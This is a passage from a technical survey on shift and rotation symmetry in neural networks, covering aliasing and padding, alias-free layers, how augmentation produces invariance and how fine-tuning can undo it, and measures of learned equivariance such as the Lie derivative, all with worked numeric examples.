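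Floating-point rounding affects even the exact cases. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These errors are usually tiny, as in Wang's networks, but later layers can magnify them.

### Image borders

A filter near the edge of an image needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks supply zeros. This zero padding can reveal absolute position. For example, suppose a filter shifts every value in a row of five pixels one place to the left, and the row has one bright pixel of value 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the bright pixel starts at the right end, it moves to the fourth place and the maximum of the row is still 1, but if it starts at the left end, it moves off the row and the maximum becomes 0.

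Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that a network with a single 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling could perfectly distinguish a patch at the top left from the same patch at the bottom right. In deeper networks, the effect reaches far into the image. ResNet-18 could still classify the position of objects 128 pixels from the border, and every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of a border.

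How far from the border a network can classify position depends on its weights. Networks with frozen random filters could do it only fairly close to the border. Networks with filters trained on ImageNet could do it further away, although those filters weren't trained to report position, and networks trained on the position task could do it the furthest away.

A second experiment shows how this can mislead a classifier. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A zero-padded network scored 99.8% on similar test images but 8.4% when the two classes swapped vertical positions.

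Changing the padding removed the dependence on position. Circular padding, which wraps the image around, gave 73.7% on both tests. Full convolution, which pads with enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel, gave 89.7% on both. In the five-pixel example, it would keep the bright pixel in an added margin. Full convolution also enlarges the feature maps, and a ResNet-50 using it trained 15% more slowly. Both changes address only the border, so a stride can still break the symmetry.

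### Blurring and adaptive grids

The standard way to reduce aliasing in signal processing is to blur before discarding samples. Zhang applies this to max pooling by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and then subsampling. In the eight-pixel example, the two outputs become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are closer than before and now have the same average.

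Consistency is the share of images that keep their predicted class under two different shifts. On ImageNet, blurring raised a ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the filter, and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Blurring gives only approximate invariance because nonlinearities follow it. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies a ReLU, the first output becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages differ again. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) shows that even an ideal blur would not prevent this loss of invariance.

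Their alternative makes the sampling grid depend on the image. Keeping every second pixel in both directions allows four possible grids, and shifting the image by one pixel swaps them. The layer computes the total strength of the values on each grid and keeps the grid with the highest total. The original and shifted images then produce the same values, possibly at different positions, and this remains true after a pointwise nonlinearity.

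With circular padding, the adaptive networks were 100% consistent on CIFAR10 under whole-pixel circular shifts, even before training. ResNet-18 with the strongest blur reached 98.19%, but fell to 89.21% on upside-down images, while the adaptive version stayed at 100%. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, the adaptive ResNet-18 reached only 95.12%.

An adaptive grid makes the final prediction invariant, but the displacement of the features depends on the grid chosen, so networks that output an image must also restore the correct positions. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) adds a matching upsampling step to do this. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extends exactly equivariant subsampling from shifts to other groups, including rotations.

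### Alias-free layers

Adaptive grids do not handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) instead treats each feature map as samples of a continuous image. At every nonlinearity, the network moves the features to a grid twice as fine, applies the nonlinearity, filters out the high frequencies and returns to the coarser grid. It also keeps a 10-pixel margin around the image and uses much stronger filters than earlier networks.

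Karras and colleagues measured equivariance in decibels, where an increase of 20 means the typical error is ten times smaller. For shifts, their image generator improved from 16.2 to 66.7 decibels. For rotations by arbitrary angles, it improved from 10.8 to 40.5 after they also replaced the 3 × 3 filters with single-pixel ones and made the downsampling filters radially symmetric. Using p4 group convolutions instead gave only 17.1 decibels, as one might expect, since they guarantee equivariance only to quarter-turns.

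The nonlinearity determines how fine the temporary grid must be. *Low-Rank Clebsch--Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) uses a quadratic function, which at most doubles the highest frequency, so a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough for an exact result. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, creates infinitely many frequencies. In an untrained block with GELU, the relative error was about 0.1 on the original grid, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ on a grid twice as fine and 6 × 10⁻⁶ on one three times as fine.

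Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, brought alias-free layers to a Transformer for images. They also chose a form of attention that commutes with fractional shifts. Their smaller model shows what adaptive grids and alias-free layers each restore:

| Version of the network | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Adaptive grids | 100.0% | 87.5% |
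| Alias-free layers | 99.2% | 98.7% |

A single unsuitable layer can make a network much less equivariant. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, rebuilt a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, from alias-free parts and raised its equivariance to circular shifts from 38 to 82 decibels. Restoring only the max pooling reduced this to 46, and restoring only the zero padding reduced it to 40. Quadratic-type activations also did worse than GELU, at 56 decibels, probably because they magnify rounding errors. The fully alias-free network ran about seven times slower than the original.

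### Consequences for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning cannot remove the part of a symmetry that survives sampling exactly, such as quarter-turns in a p4 network whose layer sizes all meet the condition above. But whether a symmetry survives exactly depends on the image size as well as the layers. Switching such a network from 33-pixel to 32-pixel images can break this exact symmetry even if the weights stay the same.

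Where equivariance is only approximate, training can increase the error even in a network designed to suppress it. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) added anti-aliasing layers to an image generator and found that its equivariance to shifts gradually deteriorated during training. The paper proposes that training amplified the small amount of aliasing left by border pixels and nonlinearities because this aliasing helped to reduce the loss. To counter this, it added a penalty on the difference between the output for a shifted input and the shifted output for the original input. Such a penalty works through the weights, so its effect could fade if fine-tuning omits it.

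The equivariance gained from thorough anti-aliasing can survive transfer, however. Karras and colleagues trained generators on 70,000 photographs of faces, then on 1,336 faces from works of art. After transfer, the rotation-equivariant version's equivariance score went from 64.8 to 66.3 decibels for shifts and from 47.6 to 48.6 for rotations. The change of task was fairly mild, since both involve generating faces, and the scores come from different datasets, but they show no sign of a loss.

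Partial repairs help less when objects move far. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found that blurring or full convolution only slightly improved how an untrained VGG network handled these large shifts, and that pretraining on ImageNet helped much more.

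## How data augmentation produces invariance, and why later training can undo it

An unrestricted network can represent both symmetric and asymmetric functions, so any symmetry it has after training comes from the loss and the data. Augmentation makes the loss symmetric. Fine-tuning replaces that loss, and whether the symmetry survives then depends on how the new loss varies just outside the equivariant subspace E.

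### The augmented loss

The ordinary loss of a network f with weights W is its average error on the training data:

R(W) = average over (x, y) of ℓ(f_W(x), y),

where ℓ compares an output with the correct label. Augmentation also averages over the group:

R_aug(W) = average over g and (x, y) of ℓ(f_W(ρ₁(g)x), ρ₂(g)y).

The average weights every transformation in a finite group equally. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, it uses the Haar measure, the continuous counterpart of equal weighting. Equal weighting matters because multiplying every group element by a fixed one then only reorders the average. Nordenfors and colleagues therefore exclude augmentation that favours some transformations over others. They also treat the average as exact, although in practice each training step uses only a few sampled transformations.

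Their analysis uses an identity that moves the transformation from the data to the weights. Let g·W be the weights obtained by replacing every layer matrix M with ρ(g)Mρ(g)⁻¹, where the first ρ is the representation on that layer's outputs and the second is the representation on its inputs. E contains the layers that this operation leaves unchanged.

1. Giving the network the input ρ₁(g)x has the same effect as giving x to a network with weights g⁻¹·W and then applying ρ₂(g) to the output. This follows layer by layer if the nonlinearities are equivariant.
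2. The loss then compares ρ₂(g) times an output with ρ₂(g) times a label. If the loss is invariant, the two factors of ρ₂(g) have no effect.
3. The augmented loss is therefore an average of ordinary losses at transformed weights: R_aug(W) = average over g of R(g·W).

For the layer f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the group that swaps the two inputs, the augmented loss is the mean of R(w₁, w₂) and R(w₂, w₁).

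At a point in E, all the transformed weights coincide, and differentiating the identity gives

∇R_aug(W) = Π_G ∇R(W).

Π_G averages the gradient over all its transformed versions. This average is the gradient's orthogonal projection onto the space of equivariant layers, so the component orthogonal to that space averages to zero.

### Conditions on the group and the layers

Nordenfors and colleagues assume that the group is compact. This covers all finite groups and the group of rotations, but not the group of all rotations and shifts in unbounded space. They also assume that the nonlinearities are equivariant and the loss is invariant, as the derivation above requires. For an invariant classifier, the loss is automatically invariant because transforming the input doesn't change its label.

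Most networks restrict their layers, for instance to convolutions with small filters. The remaining condition is that the space of allowed layers must be compatible with the group, meaning that projecting a layer onto that space and averaging it over the group give the same result in either order.

A 3 × 3 filter whose nonzero weights form a cross meets this condition for quarter-turns, because a rotated cross is still a cross. A lopsided filter that allows a weight in the top-left corner but not in all the other corners fails it, because averaging the filter's four rotations puts weights in every corner, including those the architecture fixes at zero. Fully connected, residual, attention and recurrent layers satisfy the condition under the usual representations.

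### What augmented training does near E

Nordenfors and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, training with augmentation stays in E if it starts there. At points in E, the gradient of the augmented loss has no component pointing out of E. Gradient flow therefore stays in E, as does gradient descent if every step uses the full augmented loss.

This result also holds only if the program stores the allowed layers in an orthonormal basis. Suppose the program in the swap example stores c instead of the second weight, with w₂ = 2c. At w = (1, 1), a symmetric gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) becomes −0.5 for w₁ and −1 for c. Even though the loss is symmetric, a step of size 0.5 then gives the asymmetric weights w = (1.25, 2).

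Their theorem states that augmented training and training restricted to E have the same stationary points in E, meaning points where the gradient is zero and training stops. Augmentation therefore neither adds nor removes symmetric solutions.

Such a point can be stable under restricted training but unstable under augmented training. Restricted training can only move within E, so a point is stable if the loss rises in every direction inside E. Augmented training can also move in directions that leave E, and the loss may fall along them. Every strict minimum of the augmented loss that lies in E is also a strict minimum for restricted training, but the reverse is not always true.

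Nordenfors and colleagues construct a counterexample, which can be reduced to two weights. The network is f(x) = exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and the loss is −y·f(x). The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 1. These data are already symmetric under the swap, so augmentation changes nothing. The average loss is

½[cosh(w₁ + w₂) − cosh(w₁ − w₂)].

On the line w₁ = w₂, the second term is constant and the loss has its minimum at (0, 0). Off the line, the loss falls as the difference between the weights grows. Restricted training therefore settles at (0, 0), while augmented training moves away from it if a disturbance makes the weights even slightly unequal. The loss function is artificial, but the example shows that augmentation does not always make E attract nearby weights.

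They also tested the theory on networks that classify handwritten digits. They kept the weights in E for 250 epochs (passes through the data), then removed the restriction and continued training with augmentation. With cross-shaped filters, an orthonormal basis and gradients computed on the whole dataset, the weights were about 10⁻⁷ from E after 50 more epochs. With batches of 100 images, the distance reached about 5 × 10⁻³ within 50 steps, and with single images the weights moved much further. Small batches sample the group unevenly, so the parts of the gradient that point away from E don't cancel exactly at each step.

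In a further experiment with fully connected networks and four different groups, the weights left the equivariant subspace E during augmented training for all four groups. Rounding or incomplete sampling of the group presumably started the drift. The drift was slower for groups where E had fewer dimensions relative to the full weight space. E had 25% of the dimensions for quarter-turns and about 0.13% for shifts combined with quarter-turns.

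### How training without augmentation leaves E

Suppose augmented pretraining has given the layer f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the symmetric weights (1, 1). The new task is also symmetric, but its only training example is x = (1, 0) with correct output y = 2. The loss is ½(f − y)² and the step size is 0.5.

The network's output is 1, so the gradient is (1 − 2) × (1, 0) = (−1, 0). This is the sum of (−0.5, −0.5), which lies in E, and (−0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to E. Plain training uses both parts. Augmented training averages the gradient with its swapped version, (0, −1), which leaves only the part in E.

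Restricted training stores a single coefficient c and sets w = c(1, 1)/√2, which is an orthonormal parametrisation of E. c starts at √2, and its gradient is −1/√2. One step raises c by 0.5/√2, which increases each weight by 0.25.

| | Plain training | Augmented training | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After one step | (1.5, 1) | (1.25, 1.25) | (1.25, 1.25) |
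| After two steps | (1.75, 1) | (1.4375, 1.4375) | (1.4375, 1.4375) |
| Limit | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Final output for (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Plain training ends at the weights (2, 1), which give the right output for (1, 0) and the wrong one for (0, 1). More training on (1, 0) cannot correct this, because the error on that case is already zero and so is the gradient. The symmetric weights (2, 2) would also fit (1, 0) perfectly, but the plain loss is zero at both settings, so training has no reason to move from (2, 1) to (2, 2).

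To see why nothing pushes the weights back, write them as (m + e, m − e), where e measures the asymmetry. The two losses are then

plain: ½(m + e − 2)²
augmented: ½[(m − 2)² + e²].

The augmented loss penalises any nonzero e. The plain loss depends only on the sum m + e, so it is equally low for any m and e that sum to 2. Ordinary weight decay would make matters worse by shrinking w₂ towards zero while the training case kept w₁ near 2.

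The same difference appears in larger networks. Let W = X + Y, where X is in E and Y is the departure from it. For small Y, Nordenfors and Flinth describe training by approximate equations for the rate of change of Y:

augmented: dY/dt ≈ −H_aug Y
plain: dY/dt ≈ −(outward part of ∇R(X)) − HY,

where H_aug and H are matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. With augmentation, a network with Y = 0 has no reason to leave E. Without it, the outward part of the gradient is generally not zero, so Y starts to grow at once. To counter this, Nordenfors and Flinth add a penalty on the distance from E, which can make E attract the weights.

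In practice, augmentation is random, so a single step can move the weights out of E even when training as a whole returns them to it. In the example, a step on (1, 0) gives weights of (1.5, 1), and a later step on the swapped case (0, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5). As long as both cases keep appearing, the weights approach (2, 2). Fine-tuning without augmentation removes the swapped case, so later steps no longer correct the difference between the two weights.

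Experiments on digits are consistent with this account. In the four-group experiment, Nordenfors and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation, all starting from E. For every group, the networks trained without augmentation moved further from E. Nordenfors and Flinth started convolutional networks close to E and applied their penalty to both kinds of training. At an intermediate penalty strength, the augmented network stayed near E while the unaugmented one drifted considerably. With a penalty 10,000 times weaker, the augmented network drifted too.

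Some fine-tuning data cause little drift. If the swapped case (0, 1) is already in the training set, plain and augmented training are identical. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) similarly reports that, for networks that reconstruct fine detail in simulated fluid flow, equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, even without explicit augmentation. The effect was stronger for data from the middle of a channel than from near its walls, where the flow varies more with direction.

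The outward gradient also disappears if the network already solves the new task. If the correct output for (1, 0) had been 1, the weights would not have moved. How much symmetry fine-tuning removes therefore depends on how unbalanced the new data are and how much the network must change to fit them.

A network with built-in symmetry stays in E even when trained on unbalanced data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) also proves that, if the loss is invariant, the orientation of each training example does not affect the network's gradient descent updates. In the table's restricted column, for example, training uses only the case (1, 0) and still matches augmented training.

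### Training that starts outside E

Networks normally start from random weights, which are not in E, so the theorems above explain little about how they become invariant. Duan and Montúfar (2025) answer this question for deep linear networks in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*. These networks have several layers but no nonlinearities, so the layers together multiply the input by a single matrix. A narrow middle layer limits the rank of this matrix, roughly the number of independent features it can pass on, and this limit makes fitting the matrix harder than ordinary linear regression.

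Duan and Montúfar prove that augmentation and built-in invariance lead to the same global optimum when the loss is squared error, the group is finite and cyclic, and training uses every transformation of every example. Under these conditions, the two methods also have the same critical points, where the gradient over the allowed matrices is zero, and all of these points are invariant. Only one is a minimum. The others are saddles, from which the loss falls in some direction, so there is no non-invariant minimum in which augmented training could get stuck.

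The two-weight example behaves the same way. Resuming augmented training from the damaged weights (2, 1) moves them to (2, 1.25), then (2, 1.4375), and finally back to (2, 2), which repairs the symmetry completely.

Duan and Montúfar checked the theory on 1,000 small images of the digits 0 to 8, each in four orientations. A two-layer linear network trained on these images became nearly invariant, but the asymmetric part of its weight matrix grew before it shrank towards zero, so stopping training early could leave considerable asymmetry.

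They warn that the results generally fail for more complicated networks or other losses. In their own tests with nonlinear two-layer networks, augmentation and built-in invariance reached similar losses late in training, but more expressive networks learned invariance from the data less easily. The results for linear networks therefore make augmentation look more effective than it generally is.

### Averages of many networks

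Stronger guarantees exist for an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting weights whose outputs are averaged. Gerken and Kessel prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) that, with full augmentation, the average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, even though the individual networks are not. This holds throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

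Two copies of the two-weight layer show how this can happen. One starts at (1.5, 0.5) and the other at (0.5, 1.5), so their average is (1, 1). One augmented step on the task above moves them to (1.625, 0.875) and (0.875, 1.625). Neither is symmetric, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), is. Augmented training keeps the two networks mirror images of each other, so their asymmetries cancel in the average. One step without augmentation instead moves them to (1.75, 0.5) and (1.25, 1.5), whose average, (1.5, 1), is not symmetric.

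Gerken and Kessel measured the effect on networks that predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied across orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual networks.

They also trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing and tested them on digits. An ensemble of 100 networks trained with augmentation gave the same prediction as for the original image in an average of 3.85 out of 4 orientations, compared with 3.41 for a single network trained with augmentation and 4 for a network with built-in symmetry. With 16 rotations, interpolation makes even built-in symmetry inexact, and the ensemble averaged 15.24, about the same as the equivariant network's 15.08.

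*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the result holds for ensembles of finite networks, not just infinitely wide ones. It also holds for any compact group and for stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation. It requires an architecture whose allowed layers remain allowed after transformation, and an initialisation that makes a set of weights and its transformed version equally likely. Ordinary Gaussian initialisation does this for such architectures.

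This requirement limits the use of ensembles in transfer learning. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) notes that the theorem gives little information about a single network, because a single starting point is a symmetric distribution only if it lies in E. The same reasoning applies to an ensemble fine-tuned from many copies of one pretrained network. If the pretrained weights are slightly outside E, all the copies start with the same asymmetry, and averaging their predictions may not remove it.

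### Where learned invariance sits

A network can be invariant even if its individual layers are not equivariant, because a later layer can remove differences that earlier ones preserve. The weights' distance from E can therefore overstate the asymmetry of the output. Which layers produce the invariance also matters for transfer, because engineers often replace the last ones.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, trained ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and compared their features and outputs across eight rotations. All the networks were more than 98% accurate. The equivariance of the convolutional layers jumped slightly at the start of training but did not increase after that. The invariance of the features entering the classifier and of the final class probabilities did increase during training. They conclude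 that the final layers produce most of the learned invariance.

Their measure of layer equivariance checks whether each channel rotates with the image, so it would miss a layer that learned rotated copies of the same filter in different channels, a possibility Cohen and Welling described. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow for this by comparing each channel with its best match among all the layer's channels.

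They trained the same small convolutional network separately on upright digits, on digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees, and on rotated digits whose labels included the orientation. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, so these layers contained rotated copies of filters, but to about the same extent whether or not the training images were rotated. The three networks differed clearly only near the output, after global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean.

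Augmentation with shifts affected earlier layers. When Bruintjes and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR10 with random crops, its features became more stable under shifts from the middle layers onwards. The equivariance and invariance scores were the same, which means that each channel had become invariant on its own, rather than forming groups with other channels that swap responses when the image shifts. In the cases they tested, augmentation thus mostly added invariance.

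A network can have a high equivariance or invariance score at its output and a low equivariance score in earlier layers. Bruintjes and colleagues found that some of the large pretrained models with the least rotation equivariance in their earlier layers, including a vision Transformer, had the most at the end. Wider networks also had less shift equivariance in their intermediate layers than narrower ones, but about the same invariance in the final part.

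More recent measurements suggest that augmentation has a somewhat larger effect in the deeper layers. *SEIS* (2026) found that equivariance falls and invariance rises with depth, and that augmentation with rotations, shifts and similar transformations strengthens both equivariance and invariance. In a segmentation network, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.09 to 0.18 at the bottleneck, the narrowest point between the half that compresses the image and the half that rebuilds it. In the rebuilding half, it mainly increased equivariance, which segmentation requires. The studies use different measures and transformations, so it remains unclear how early in the network augmentation has an effect, but all of them find high invariance in the late layers of classifiers.

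### Replacing the final layer

If a network's feature extractor, the part before the final classifier, is exactly invariant, then any new final layer added to it will also give invariant outputs. But Kvinge and colleagues point out that a network can be invariant even when its feature extractor is not. Replacing the classifier may then remove the invariance, even if the extractor stays frozen.

Suppose a frozen extractor gives the features (2, 1) for an upright image and (2, −1) for the same image after a half-turn. The old classifier used only the first feature, so it gave both images the same score. An engineer replaces it with a new linear layer, sets the weights to zero and trains them on the upright image alone, with a target score of 3. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights in the direction of that image's features, (2, 1), and ends at (1.2, 0.6). The upright image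 now scores 3, and the turned image scores 1.8.

Training the new layer on both orientations gives the weights (1.5, 0), and both images score 3. The frozen features therefore still contain everything needed for an invariant classifier, but training only on upright images does not push the second feature's weight to zero.

Real features are likely to fall between these extremes. Kvinge and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on several other kinds of image. The features were far more invariant to rotation than those of untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant than those of networks with built-in symmetry. A new final layer can therefore keep much of the learned invariance, but it can also magnify any remaining asymmetry. For example, if the new layer gives a feature a weight of 100, a difference of 0.01 in that feature changes the score by 1.

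## Measuring learned equivariance with the Lie derivative and other tests

A network that learned its symmetry from augmentation is rarely exactly equivariant, so fine-tuning can only change how close it is to equivariance. Measuring that change requires an equivariance error, which is zero for an exactly equivariant network. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and two of them can give opposite rankings of the same networks.

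### The Lie derivative

Undoing the transformation on the output turns the equivariance equation, f(ρ₁(g)x) = ρ₂(g)f(x), into

ρ₂(g)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g)x) = f(x).

The left-hand side describes a procedure: transform the input, run the network, then transform the output back. For an equivariant network, the result is the same for every g. If the group is continuous, one can start at the identity, where the two sides always agree, and ask how fast the left-hand side changes as the transformation begins. Write g_t for the rotation by an angle t. The Lie derivative of f is this rate of change:

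Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(g_t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g_t)x)] at t = 0.

Gruver and colleagues summarise it in one number, the local equivariance error:

LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

As an example, take the function f(x) = x₁² + c·x₂² on the plane. With c = 1 it is the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. As a rotation begins, x₁ changes at the rate −x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁. The output is a single number that should stay the same, so there is nothing to transform back, and

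Lf(x) = 2x₁·(−x₂) + 2c·x₂·x₁ = 2(c − 1)x₁x₂.

On the unit circle, x₁²x₂² averages 1/8, so LEE is 4(c − 1)²/8 = (c − 1)²/2. If augmented pretraining had brought c to 1.02, LEE would be 0.0002. If fine-tuning then moved c to 1.2, LEE would rise a hundredfold to 0.02, although c − 1 would rise tenfold, because LEE squares the derivative.

The derivative is zero on both axes for any c. A test set containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore give an LEE of 0 even at c = 1.2, although the outputs at the two points are 1 and 1.2.

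### Computing it by automatic differentiation

Gruver and colleagues' code uses the automatic differentiation built into training software, which applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. The code wraps the network in a function whose only input is an angle. This function rotates the image by that angle, runs the network and, if the output is also an image, rotates it back. The software differentiates the function at angle zero using a Jacobian-vector product, which gives the rates of change of all the outputs at once. Squaring these rates and averaging them over outputs and images gives LEE.

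For instance, at c = 1.2 and x = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinates change at the rates −0.8 and 0.6. The term x₁² then changes at the rate −0.96, and 1.2·x₂² at 1.152. These rates sum to 0.192, which agrees with the formula. The method does not require choosing a small test angle.

The image must rotate smoothly for this to work, so the code interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which adds some error of its own.

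### Splitting the error among layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

where df is the Jacobian of f at h(x), the matrix of its partial derivatives. To prove this, insert a transformation and its inverse between the two layers. They cancel, so the network computes the same function, but each layer now has its own transformation before it and its own inverse after it. Differentiating then gives one term per layer. For a network of N layers, the result is

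L(network) = Σ_i J_i·Lf_i,

where J_i is the Jacobian of all the layers after layer i. Each layer contributes its own error, magnified or reduced by the layers that follow.

The function x₁² + c·x₂² can be written as two layers. The first stretches one coordinate, h(x) = (x₁, s·x₂) with s² = c, and the second adds the squares. The second layer is invariant to rotation, so it contributes no error. The first has the Lie derivative (s − 1)(x₂, x₁). Multiplying this by the second layer's Jacobian, (2x₁, 2s·x₂), gives 2(s − 1)(s + 1)x₁x₂ = 2(c − 1)x₁x₂. This is the Lie derivative of the full function, so all of the error comes from the stretching layer.

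Contributions can also cancel. If one layer doubles x₂ and the next halves it, each layer has an error, but the two together have none. Gruver and colleagues plot the size of each contribution, so the plotted sizes can add up to more than the size of the total error. They estimate each size with 100 random vectors, because passing a vector backwards through the network takes much less computation than finding the full Jacobian. In vision Transformers, the largest contribution came from the first layer, which cuts the image into patches.

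### From small transformations to large ones

If the Lie derivative is zero at every input, the network is equivariant to rotation by any angle. When the input is rotated by an angle t and the network's output is transformed back, the result changes with t at a rate equal to the Lie derivative at the rotated input, also transformed back. This rate is zero at every angle, so the result always equals the output for the unrotated input.

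Gruver and colleagues give the conditions for this result. The derivative must be zero at every input and in every independent direction of the group (horizontal and vertical for image shifts, for example). Every transformation must also be reachable from the identity by a steady motion of this kind. Mirror reflection cannot be reached this way, so a network with zero error for rotations may still treat mirror images differently. LEE also cannot confirm a symmetry that holds only for discrete steps. The function x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, but its Lie derivative for rotation is nonzero at most points.

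A small local error guarantees much less than zero error, because small changes add up. If the derivative has size at most ε everywhere, a half-turn can still change the output by as much as πε. LEE's averaging over the test data is a more serious problem, because a large rotation passes through inputs that the data may not contain. The function f(x) = x₁ has zero derivative with respect to rotation at (1, 0), but a half-turn changes its output from 1 to −1. A classifier tested only on upright photographs could have a low LEE and still fail on upside-down ones.

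Gruver and colleagues describe the Lie derivative as a proxy for full equivariance. They add that a network need not tolerate the drastic changes that full equivariance covers, such as shifting an image by 75% of its width. When they repeated their main comparison with shifts of several pixels, they found similar trends.

### Sampled transformations and prediction consistency

The most direct alternative is to apply k transformations of ordinary size and average the mismatch:

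(1/k) Σ_i ‖ρ₂(g_i)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g_i)x) − f(x)‖.

This works for quarter-turns and reflections as well as continuous groups. Kvinge and colleagues define their own family of such measures for any group and call it G-empirical equivariance deviation.

The measured error depends on which transformations the tester samples. If the tester samples only half-turns, the function x₁² + c·x₂² has zero error for every c, but rotating the input (1, 0) by a quarter-turn changes the output by c − 1. Comparing layers is also difficult because they contain different amounts of numbers. Gruver and colleagues found that dividing the error by the amount of numbers in a layer gave a radically different account of which layers cause the error than dividing by its square root.

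For classifiers, a simpler test is the prediction consistency introduced earlier, here comparing each image with a copy that a transformation T shifts by a whole number of pixels:

consistency = share of x for which top class of f(Tx) = top class of f(x).

The test needs no assumptions about the features, and multiplying all the class scores by a positive constant does not change its result. But it misses any change too small to alter the label, such as a fall in the winning class's probability from 0.99 to 0.6. It also gives a score of 100% to a network that assigns every image the same label.

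Whole-pixel shifts also miss the aliasing that pointwise nonlinearities cause. In Zhang's max-pooling example, a one-pixel shift did reveal a failure, so Gruver and colleagues' claim that such shifts overlook aliasing completely seems too strong. Still, the adaptive-grid Transformer described earlier was perfectly consistent only for whole-pixel shifts.

### Comparing features with those of other inputs

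A low error means little if the network's features barely respond to anything. Biscione and Bowers met this problem in untrained networks, some of which gave nearly the same features for every image. Their invariance metric corrects for it by using two averages of cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. T is the average similarity between an object's features at a reference position and at a shifted one. U is the average similarity between the features of different objects at the same two positions. The metric is

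I = (T − U)/(1 − U).

If T and U are both 0.98, the features have collapsed and I is 0. If T is 0.98 and U is 0.5, I is 0.96, which indicates real invariance.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so the metric does not change if fine-tuning doubles every feature, but it also does not detect transformations that change only the length. The metric becomes unstable when U is close to 1. For example, with U at 0.98, raising T from 0.984 to 0.992 raises I from 0.2 to 0.6. It also measures only invariance, so features that rotate correctly with the image can score badly.

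Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, use distances instead. Their sensitivity ratio is

sens = average ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / average ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

where g gives the network's features. The images x₁ and x₂ show the same object on the same background and differ only in the transformation, while x and x′ are any two random images from the dataset. A value of 0 means exact invariance. A value of 1 means that the transformation changes the features as much as replacing the image does.

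Scaling all the features leaves this ratio unchanged too, but the ratio can fall without any gain in invariance. Suppose transformed copies are 2 units apart and random pairs are 8 units apart, for a ratio of 0.25. If fine-tuning spreads the classes until random pairs are 16 units apart, the ratio halves to 0.125, even though transformed copies are still 2 units apart. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show this.

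### The share of the loss due to imperfect symmetry

None of these numbers shows how much the asymmetry costs in accuracy. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, answer this by splitting the loss. They rotate an input in many ways, transform each output back, and call the average of the results μ(x). This averaged prediction is exactly equivariant. For squared error with D outputs, the loss L then has two parts:

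L = L_mean + L_equiv
L_mean = average of ‖μ(x) − y‖² / D
L_equiv = average of ‖ρ₂(g)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g)x) − μ(x)‖² / D.

L_mean is the loss of the averaged prediction, and L_equiv is the spread around that prediction. The ratio L_equiv/L is the share of the loss due to imperfect symmetry. This split requires the loss and the data distribution to be invariant. For other convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used in classification, Shen and colleagues define L_equiv as L − L_mean, which is never negative.

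With only N sampled rotations, the measured spread is too small on average, and multiplying it by N/(N − 1) corrects this. Five to ten rotations were enough for stable estimates on the molecular tasks tested.

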